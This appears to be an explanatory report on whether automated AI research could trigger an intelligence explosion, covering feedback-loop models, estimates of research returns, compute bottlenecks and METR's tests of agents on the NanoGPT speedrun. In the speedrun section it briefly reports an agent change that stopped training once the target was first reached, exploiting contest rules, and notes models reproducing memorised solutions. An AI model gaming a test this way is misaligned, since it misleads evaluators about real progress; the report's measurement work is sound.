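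The apple tree offers a mechanism for the S-curve, which Jay's drawing lacked. If apples are scarce near the ground, plentiful in the middle and scarce at the top, a graph of the harvest against the agents' reach is an S-curve, and its slope at each height is the density of apples there. Different kinds of work would have different trees. Cunningham and Shetty drew the main training run as a tree with most of its apples near the top, because testing changes at full scale is slow and expensive. They expected more low apples in techniques for improving a finished model's results, such as prompts and scaffolds. They based these drawings on judgement, not measurement, and called the self-improving version of the model "just a proof of concept".

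### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI may also improve unevenly during this process. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which affect output in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities have to improve for the feedback loop to continue. AI could therefore keep getting better at making AI training cheaper without a similar acceleration in its ability to run a business, for example.

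The condition for broad capabilities has an extra term for how the effect of algorithmic progress on them changes over time. Suppose the feedback loops for algorithmic efficiency total 1.1, so efficiency accelerates. At first, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency might raise broad capability by 1 per cent. If that effect weakens by 0.2 per cent for each further 1 per cent rise in efficiency, the total for broad capability is 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9. Broad capability still improves, but its percentage growth rate falls while efficiency's rises.

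The effect could weaken because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while other work may need training data that developers don't have. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, though they call this distinction a simplification. Methods that improve algorithms would probably also help wherever a computer can check the answer, including much of mathematics and programming. The economic effects could be large but "exceptionally jagged", with breakthroughs in some fields and slow progress in others.

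An S-curve model therefore needs to specify which capability its vertical axis measures. The curve for narrow capability could be steep while the curve for broad capability is flattening. A benchmark that consists mostly of programming and mathematics would track the narrow curve and would not show the difference.

### Loops that cross the threshold together

Dividing AI development into parts has so far made acceleration harder to sustain, because one part can delay the others. Parts can also strengthen each other. Suppose each gain at either of two rival laboratories leads, one round later, to a gain 0.8 times as large at the same laboratory and one 0.3 times as large at the other. On its own, each laboratory is sub-critical, and a gain of 1 would be followed by gains of 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51.

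Together the two laboratories are super-critical, because the total gain in each round is 1.1 times the one before. A gain of 1 at the first laboratory leads to gains of 0.8 there and 0.3 at the rival, a total of 1.1. In the next round the rival passes some of its gain back, and the total rises to 1.21, then 1.33. The first laboratory's own gains go 1, 0.8, 0.73 and 0.728 before rising to 0.76, so its managers would see three rounds of shrinking gains while the total was growing.

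Burtsev proved a general version, without delays, for any number of organisations. He arranges the feedback within and between organisations in a grid and divides each entry by how quickly research is getting harder for the organisation that receives the gain. The joint reproduction number is the grid's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the gains are eventually multiplied each round. If it is above 1, the whole group is super-critical, even if every member's own reproduction number is below 1.

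Each laboratory has to learn from the other for this to happen. If the rival learned from the first laboratory but the first learned nothing from the rival, the joint number would stay at 0.8. With cross-feedback of 0.3 one way and 0.1 the other, it would be 0.97, still just below 1. Weaker links can be enough when there are more laboratories. Five laboratories with internal feedback of 0.8 would have a joint number of 1.04 if each received only 0.06 from each of the others.

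Gains can pass between AI developers through published research, shared software, staff who change jobs and access to the same models. To see how the strength of these links might matter, Burtsev simulated three settings. Research effort is relative to the single-loop model described earlier, and the dates are for the first organisation to reach each level:

| Setting | Research effort | Delay in the loop | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
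|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Rival blocs | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

In the closed setting, the leading laboratory starts exactly at the threshold and shares little. In the open setting, every organisation starts below the threshold, but strong links between organisations produce the shortest gap between AGI and superintelligence, despite the lowest research effort. The rival blocs reach AGI first because they put in more effort, but they take longer to get from AGI to superintelligence.

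This doesn't show that openness generally speeds up AI. Burtsev changed the effort, the delay and the links at the same time, using illustrative values. Real laboratories also duplicate one another's work, and if two have already found the same improvement, sharing it helps neither. It is safer to conclude that evidence from inside one company can't establish that AI development as a whole is sub-critical.

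### Software, chips and money

The same mathematics applies when the linked parts are fields of research instead of laboratories. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let researchers run more software experiments. Davidson and colleagues built a growth model in which research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. The model also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth in the model becomes faster than exponential if the technological and economic feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

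Davidson and colleagues' simulation mentioned earlier, which reached a singularity within six years, starts with AI already able to do all software research. Tasks that AI can't yet do would slow growth, but they found that such bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The speed of automation outside software is therefore one of the main assumptions behind the six-year figure.

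The economic loop, in which revenue from AI pays for more chips, can work without new algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it already operates within individual AI companies, before AI has a large effect on the whole economy. They leave economic loops out of their main estimate, partly because they expect large ones to be slower.

The delays are a major reason why linked loops might produce several separate accelerations. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects AI to automate software research first, then chip design, then the building and running of chip factories. It gives rough figures for what happens as each loop joins the others:

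| Loops at work | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | months, to train a new model | 50% | 12 factors of ten |
| Software and chip design | many months, to make new chips | 75% | 18 factors of ten |
| Software, chip design and chip production | years, to build factories | 90% | 23 factors of ten |

Effective computing power counts better software as if it were extra chips. The odds rise down the table partly because the loops reinforce each other and partly because chip production, unusually, can grow without new ideas. If robots can build everything that chip-making requires, twice as many robots can build twice as much. The odds don't account for regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. They are judgements about very uncertain technology, and the estimates of headroom are even rougher.

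Forethought considers a scenario close to a series of S-curves fairly plausible. Software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude, then slows. Later, chip design and production begin to accelerate, though less quickly than software did. Between these two periods, people might reasonably conclude that the intelligence explosion had ended.

### New research approaches

A flattening curve can also rise again if researchers find a new approach with more room for improvement. In Burtsev's single-loop model, the limit on capability is 1 under the current approach, but a new architecture or training method could raise that limit and make research easier at once.

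In his weakly super-critical case, the reproduction number has fallen to 0.74 by the time capability reaches 0.5. A discovery that raises the limit from 1 to 1.5 at that point doubles the number to 1.49 and keeps it above 1 until capability reaches about 0.83. A discovery that raises the limit only to 1.1 increases the number to 0.89, so AI development remains sub-critical. Progress speeds up immediately in both cases, by 78 per cent with the larger discovery and by 19 per cent with the smaller. A sudden acceleration after a breakthrough therefore does not by itself show that the feedback has become super-critical.

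If such discoveries come rarely, AI development could go through several bursts with slow periods between them. If they come often enough, the limit could move outwards as fast as AI approaches it, and a single super-critical period could last much longer. Burtsev allows for both, but his equations don't determine when a new approach will arrive. If AI can improve existing methods but only people can discover new ones, each slow period will last until people discover the next one.

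Cunningham and colleagues consider a division of labour like this plausible, with AI agents making measurable algorithmic progress but remaining less effective at major breakthroughs. They say it could end if a narrow system pursuing better benchmark scores discovered an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning while people use it. That could quickly extend narrow progress to fields where a shortage of data had held AI back.

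## What the history of research and technology shows

Scholars of technology have long described slow periods that end with a new approach. In the 1980s the management consultant Richard Foster popularised the S-curve to describe how a technology's performance responds to engineering effort. Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), described progress in computing as a series of such curves. In his account, by the time one way of building computers reaches its limits, another is ready to take over, so overall performance keeps rising exponentially even though each curve flattens.

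The usual example of one S-curve following another is the move from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, on which Solomonoff based his extrapolation. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). That compounds to a factor of more than 30 billion. But most of those decades fall within the integrated-circuit era, so the figure is at least as much evidence that a single curve can stay steep for a long time as that a new curve follows an old one.

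Stockfish, an open-source chess program, is a cleaner case. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tracked its efficiency from 2013 to 2024, measured by how much less computing it needed to play at a given strength. Efficiency rose through many small changes until 2020, then jumped when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

People tend to apply the chain argument, that a new S-curve takes over as each old one flattens, to trends that have lasted. This leaves out technologies that stalled, because a trend lasts only if a new approach replaces each one that runs out. The argument also doesn't establish when the next curve will start, and for AI a two-year gap would have very different implications from a twenty-year gap.

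### Why early growth hides the ceiling

In 1920 the population researchers Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, to US census figures from 1790 to 1910. Their curve levelled off at about 197 million. The population passed that in the 1960s and is now well over 300 million. In 2018 Felten forecast a plateau in computer chess. Stockfish jumped in strength two years later, although Felten was probably right that a limit exists.

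The formula for the logistic curve shows why these forecasts are so hard. Its percentage growth rate is g(1 − N/K), where N is the current size, K is the ceiling and g is the growth rate at the very start. Two curves with the same g and very different ceilings look like this:

| Current size | Growth rate if the ceiling is 100 | Growth rate if the ceiling is 1,000 | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
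| 5 | 95% of g | 99.5% of g | 4.5% |
| 20 | 80% of g | 98% of g | 18% |
| 50 | 50% of g | 95% of g | 47% |

At size 5, one curve has room to grow 20-fold and the other 200-fold, yet their growth rates differ by less than 5 per cent. A forecaster doesn't know g either, and a slightly higher g with the low ceiling gives the same growth rate as a slightly lower g with the high one. The forecaster can only tell the curves apart by watching the growth rate fall, and between sizes 1 and 5 it falls by 4 per cent on the lower curve and 0.4 per cent on the higher one.

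Measurements of AI progress are nowhere near that precise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves by between 2 and 6 times a year, a range too wide to reveal a slowdown of 4 per cent. A clearer signal would take time to appear. If a quantity doubles every year at first, the curve with the lower ceiling goes from size 5 to its midpoint in a little over four years.

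### Ideas that get harder to find

The ceiling is hard to estimate from early data, so economists have mostly studied the return to research, r, which they can estimate while progress is still under way. Fully automated research can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips only if r exceeds 1.

The best-known estimates come from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They compared how fast a technology improves with how fast the research behind it grows. For the US economy as a whole, they measured improvement by total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. They measured research effort as a rough number of researchers, calculated by dividing spending on intellectual property, including research, by the earnings of highly educated workers.

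Erdil and colleagues recount that productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 0.27, and Bloom and colleagues' own central estimate works out at 0.32. With an r of 0.32, doubling research effort raises productivity by only about 25 per cent. Over the whole period, research effort increased nearly thirtyfold, while productivity rose to two and a half times its initial level. If AI research had returns like these, automating it would bring a burst of progress and then a long slowdown.

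Erdil and colleagues fitted a fuller model to the same data and got a similar r, about 0.25. But they also found little evidence in the data that research drives productivity. Research effort and productivity rise together so steadily that 67 yearly figures carry about as much information on their separate effects as three independent ones would. A statistical test couldn't rule out that research effort, measured this way, had no effect on productivity. The estimate of r therefore assumes that research drives productivity, and support for that assumption has to come from other evidence.

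It is hard to find a measure of research effort that matches the measure of improvement. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of light, which has fallen enormously. They gave up because light got cheaper through better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they couldn't work out whose research to count.

### Higher returns in software

Returns look better in software. Erdil and colleagues estimated r for four fields, using the number of people who had published on each subject as the measure of effort:

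| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | Range (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Logic solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, improved much more slowly than computer vision but have a much higher r, or return on research effort. This is because the number of vision researchers was nearly doubling every year, while the number working on logic solvers grew by less than a tenth a year. A field can therefore improve quickly and have a low return, if it improves quickly mainly because many more people are working on it.

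Each row is based on a single figure for overall improvement, so the estimates depend heavily on the starting assumptions and on who counts as a researcher in the field. Only the range for logic solvers is entirely above 1.

Stockfish offers far more data, with 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily count of results from the games developers use to test whether a change helps. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of completed tests by 23 per cent. The simple ratio of these rates gives an r of 2.4, but when Erdil and colleagues fitted a model to the whole history, they got 0.83, which is below the threshold.

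The ratio is reliable only once both growth rates are steady. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of about 19 per cent, so Stockfish was improving far faster than it could have kept up. A technology in its fast early years can easily appear to have a return above 1 when it doesn't. This matters for AI because most estimates for language models use the simple ratio. The chess result is also an imperfect guide to AI labour because it measures effort by computer testing rather than by people.

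### From past returns to a forecast

Eth and Davidson based their forecast in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) on these figures, giving most weight to computer vision, the field closest to today's AI. They also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm improved by 28 per cent a year on very large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year. That suggests an r of 4, though they warned readers to treat this estimate with particular caution.

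They then raised the estimates for two reasons. First, gains in training efficiency are multiplied by gains made after training, such as those from fine-tuning, better scaffolds and running the model faster. Anthropic had informally estimated that gains after training were equivalent to 3 times more computing power a year, about the same as the 2.8 times from better training algorithms. Including them might double r. Second, efficiency measures leave out new abilities, such as ChatGPT's skill at conversation compared with the model underneath it. Including these might double r again. The adjusted range for r was about 1 to 4.

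A third adjustment went in the opposite direction. Researchers had more computing power each year of the period and could run more and larger experiments, so some of the progress attributed to people in the estimates may have come from the added computing power. To allow for a fixed supply of chips, Eth and Davidson lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2.

Eth and Davidson had other reasons to think that r might exceed 1. Each doubling of spending on semiconductor research has coincided with about seven halvings in the cost of computing, or five for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, so returns in a related technology have been far above 1 for decades. These figures may be too high, because factories also cut costs through experience and larger production runs, and much of the spending went on more expensive experiments rather than more thinking. Eth and Davidson also saw no reason why the best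 possible software should be only slightly more capable than the first AI systems able to do all AI research. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 per cent if hardware stayed fixed and there were no social obstacles.

The final range runs from half the threshold to twice the threshold, so it barely indicates whether the true value is above or below it. All three adjustments are judgements, and the upward ones use facts about language models to correct an estimate for image recognition. Still, the result depends heavily on computing power, because removing its growth was enough to shift the range from almost entirely above 1 to centred on 1.

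Newer estimates of r for language models are still close to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists a 2025 estimate of 1.89 by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. The paper's own central estimate is 1.07, based on comparing the growth of laboratory staff with a pooled estimate of efficiency gains. That pooled estimate is based mainly on the cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Excluding the effect of better hardware, this cost has fallen by a factor of 3.2 a year, which on its own would give an r of 1.36.

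Cunningham and colleagues (2026) arrive at exactly 1. They count computing power for experiments as part of research effort, along with staff, and take both to have tripled every year. They also take algorithmic efficiency to have tripled every year, but list several other estimates. If research effort triples annually, these imply very different returns:

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
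|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 |
| Initial training, the figure they use | 3 times | 1.00 |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.14 |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.10 |

The basic measurement varies too much for anyone to say which side of the threshold AI is on. In the simulations of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, knowing the speed of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for knowing everything else exactly.

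### From human researchers to AI researchers

All of these estimates describe human labour, so applying them to AI requires assuming that AI labour advances a field in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues make this assumption explicitly. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental computing power into a single quantity, research effort, and assume that only its total affects how fast algorithms improve.

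If that is right, history is informative because it records how much harder each improvement became as earlier ones accumulated. The assumption could be wrong in either direction. AI agents might use up the improvements that suit them and then stall, as in the apple-picking model. Or they might choose research directions better than the best people and find improvements that no number of additional human researchers would have found. History has no example of such researchers.

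The record also contains no evidence about very sudden growth in the workforce. Staff at leading laboratories have grown by a factor of 2 to 3 a year, whereas automation could multiply research labour many times over, and much faster. Past data can't test Trammell's limit on how much research effort a project can use at once, or Eth and Davidson's expectation that automated researchers would duplicate less of one another's work than people do.

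Even a perfect estimate of r, the ratio λ/β, would not determine how fast an explosion would be. The speed depends on the separate values of λ and β, which can't be estimated from steady growth of the kind AI has roughly had.

### Whether labour can replace computing power

AI could supply a great deal of research labour without supplying any chips. Whether that would be enough depends on how well labour can replace experiments, which need chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that results from a 1% change in their relative price. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output.

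Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and labour then grows 100-fold while computing power stays fixed:

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in research effort | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30-fold | r above 1 |
| 1 | 10-fold | r above 2 |
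| 0.5 | 2-fold | ideas must get easier to find |

In the last row, even unlimited labour can only double research effort. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next one so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers could already have started one. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, so whether an explosion is possible depends on the elasticity.

One estimate of how easily computing power substitutes for research labour uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If it substitutes easily for labour, the laboratories should have bought much more of it per employee, and they did. Compute per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in its price relative to wages. That gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, well into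 the range where an intelligence explosion is possible.

The second version of the model counts experiments instead of raw computing power. A test on a tiny model may reveal little about the largest ones, so researchers might need experiments close to the frontier, which get more expensive as frontier models grow. Their price rose faster than wages. In this version the elasticity is −0.10, which the theory doesn't allow but which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Labour and experiments would then be almost perfect complements, so adding labour without more frontier experiments would achieve almost nothing.

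Both results come from the same 27 observations. The data on computing power for research matter most but are the weakest, because laboratories don't publish them. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, the number of frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate for the same company and year, in which final training runs used only 10 per cent of the computing power for research and development, and experiments used the rest. Using the wrong ratio would not harm the results if the true ratio never changed, but nobody knows whether it did.

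There is some evidence against the first version too. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the elasticity, but the elasticity collapsed. Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive in a 2026 paper. Experiments that vary staff and computing power separately would provide much better evidence than company accounts.

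Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, which is the usual reply to the worry about chips. Eth and Davidson give the example that if someone could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. This reply holds if experiments of a fixed size stay useful, but not if they have to keep up with the frontier. The same algorithms also make frontier models larger in effect, so a given stock of chips still supports the same number of frontier experiments.

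The dispute is therefore about whether small experiments predict large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, a fixed ability to extrapolate by a factor of 1,000 raises the number of useful experiments only once and does not change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation. They could also design experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts and stop failed runs early, but those savings also run out once little waste is left. Moving to work that needs few large experiments, such as improving scaffolds and prompts, would avoid the limit for longer, provided that such work has enough room for improvement.

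### Algorithms that need scale

Scarce chips could also hold back progress if the best algorithms help only in very large training runs. By one widely used estimate, better algorithms made the initial training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from.

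They began with a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and undid later improvements one at a time. Most made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to transformers from an older type of network called an LSTM, saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate effects gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76, which left a gap of nearly 300-fold.

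Training LSTMs and transformers at several sizes closed most of the gap. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending that trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930, a figure that still circulates. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of the gain comes from the switch to transformers and the better balance, both of which matter more in larger training runs.

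Much of what looks like steady progress in algorithms may therefore be a few discoveries becoming more valuable as developers bought more chips. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient design. The measured improvement in their algorithms is 63 per cent a year against LSTMs and zero against ordinary transformers. Progress measured against LSTMs would stop if developers stopped adding chips, and a return to research estimated from it would be far too high.

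The finding fits the model of chained S-curves fairly well, since a single change of architecture accounts for 72 per cent of the reconstructed gain. It also means small tests may not reveal the next such change, so a laboratory short of chips could miss a design that looks ordinary, or even worse than the existing one, until someone trains it at scale.

The factor of 352 is extrapolated from networks with at most 29 million parameters, far smaller than any leading model of 2023. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models, where much of the recent progress has occurred.

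*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) supports the same conclusion with an analysis of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among the best models, computing power explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Over this period, shared improvements in algorithms had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computing power, while the computing power behind the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold. With growth that large, computing power was bound to account for most of the progress. Because the study covers a period when chips were plentiful, it doesn't show what researchers could achieve without more of them.

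Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs, and they illustrate the worst case with a formula in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and computing power. With computing power at 10, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. In this case, a large number of AI researchers would soon be producing algorithms that need more computing power than is available.

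But they also offer a different explanation for the historical pattern. Developers knew they would have more chips every year, so they looked for algorithms that would make good use of them. If the supply had been fixed, they would have had good reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could do the same, and rapid progress might continue in that direction.

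Smaller models provide some support for this. Mertens and colleagues found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold among major developers in about two years, and nearly 8,000-fold when they included small developers. People trying to improve small models have clearly found ways to do it. But some of those gains may come from training small models on the output of larger ones, a method that can't help improve the best existing model.

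## What tests of AI agents on research tasks show

Historical records describe research done by people, so to see what AI labour adds, researchers give AI agents a research task and measure how much they improve on the starting point. Running models of different capability on the same task traces part of an input-output curve, where the input is the model's capability and the output is the improvement it finds. Letting each agent spend more money shows how soon it stops finding improvements.

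### Speeding up small training runs

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, left an agent system called autoresearch to work on nanochat, his open-source program for training small chat models. In about two days it found roughly 20 changes that helped a 12-layer model predict text better. The changes also helped when Karpathy tested them on a 24-layer model, and they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

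That is an 11 per cent saving, or a little under 0.6 per cent per change. The transfer to a larger model is encouraging because a change that helps a tiny model may do nothing for a big one, but 24 layers is still far from the scale of a leading model. Nobody gave a human researcher the same two days and budget, so there is no human result to compare the 11 per cent with. nanochat was also only about five months old and may have had plenty of easy improvements left.

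People have worked much longer on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026) classified its first 77 records, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of them are credited to an AI agent and a person together. METR judged none of the four to be a deep idea, but they looked much like other recent records, so they are weak evidence that agents' ideas are shallower than people's. One agent system found that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months. The contest's history doesn't record failed attempts, how much computing power the agents used, or how closely people directed them.

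### The expenditure horizon

In July, METR (2026) ran its own agents on the speedrun and measured the cost. It rated each agent by its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. The idea comes partly from the apple-picking model, in which agents start fast but people later overtake them.

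METR first estimated how much human work it took to speed up training. Two of the most prolific contributors estimated that they had spent 142 hours on six records, which together made training 9.8 per cent faster. METR also had an AI model read every contribution and estimate how many hours it had taken. Using both methods, METR arrived at about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1 per cent improvement.

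The estimated hours of work per improvement stayed about the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the growth equations, this would put β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, near zero and make the return to research enormous. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The estimates of hours are also rough: the AI judge estimated about 7 hours for a record that had taken its contributor 40.

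METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days to improve record 78, a training time of 85.56 seconds. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when METR repeated the timings. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a real improvement of about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 managed about 1 per cent.

Newer models gained more, and their gains flattened as they spent more. For GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, each doubling of the budget brought roughly the same extra speed. On that pattern, raising the budget from $5,000 to $10,000 adds about as much speed as raising it from $500 to $1,000, but costs ten times as much. At METR's price for human work, $10,000 would buy about 4 per cent extra speed, more than twice what Opus 4.8 found.

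Two models at zero and four above it would fit the flat beginning and early rise of an S-curve, but they would also fit many other shapes, since METR ran each model once on one problem. Stronger models have come out since July, so the results are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now.

The horizons depend heavily on the price of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Improvement at that point | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
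|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.1% | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the price changes the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120. METR argues that the improvement at the crossing point should be steadier than the horizon. This holds in the lower two rows but not in the first, where GPT-5.5 overtakes Opus 4.8. The true price is probably above $2,500, because the estimate leaves out about 500 additional hours that one contributor spent thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, those hours would add about 28 hours to each.

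Agents might also do better with a cheaper set-up. They had constant access to 32 chips and ran many experiments, which made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost in most runs. METR expects that a cheaper set-up would barely raise the largest improvement the agents could find.

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only changes worth about 60 per cent of the gain from Opus 4.8 and 50 per cent of the gain from GPT-5.5. One rejected change stopped training as soon as the model first reached the target, which exploits the rules of the contest more than it improves training. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", and GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small adjustments to settings. But the maintainer also praised GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds data to the chips, which it found by studying how long each training step took.

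These percentages are a rare measurement of something like Burtsev's surviving share, the part of a gain that gets through the development pipeline. At the first review, 40 to 50 per cent of the gain was lost, before anyone had tried the changes on a larger model.

Models can also do well on tests of this kind by remembering known solutions. In earlier runs that started from a much older record, METR found that models already knew some of the later improvements and applied them. It discarded those runs as evidence and chose a starting record for which no model could name the records that followed. It can't rule out that OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models on the speedrun.

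### How much stronger models help

The expenditure horizon covers agents working alone, but most AI research still involves people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

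Random assignment makes this a cleaner comparison than one between researchers who chose their own tools. Nobody worked without AI, so it measures only the difference between one model and another. The speed-up also depends on where in the task it is measured. If progress has nearly stopped by the eighth hour, a model that does slightly better can reach the same result several hours sooner, so it looks much faster than it did at the start. This was a pilot on one task where anyone can time the result, so the 1.8 figure shouldn't be applied to research as a whole.

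METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, covers far more models and tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon comes from fitting a logistic curve that predicts each AI's chance of success from the time a task takes a human expert. The curve has the same shape as an S-curve of self-improvement, but it describes how one AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

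Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' horizons double about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, a tenfold increase each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

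The length of a task is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. A small improvement could therefore raise an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, would take a much larger improvement. Steady progress would look like a sudden burst as models crossed that range. Outside it, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of task length, so this distortion shouldn't affect the recent growth in time horizons.

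Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The growth rate is therefore more certain than the horizons, unless METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for that bias.

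Even a reliable doubling time can't show that AI development is super-critical, because a model's horizon doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from AI's help in building it.

### Optimisation against research judgement

An agent can check within minutes whether a script runs faster, which makes such tasks suitable for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work whose answers are harder to check.

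METR's November report included some work of that second kind. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their test designs have improved, however, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5.

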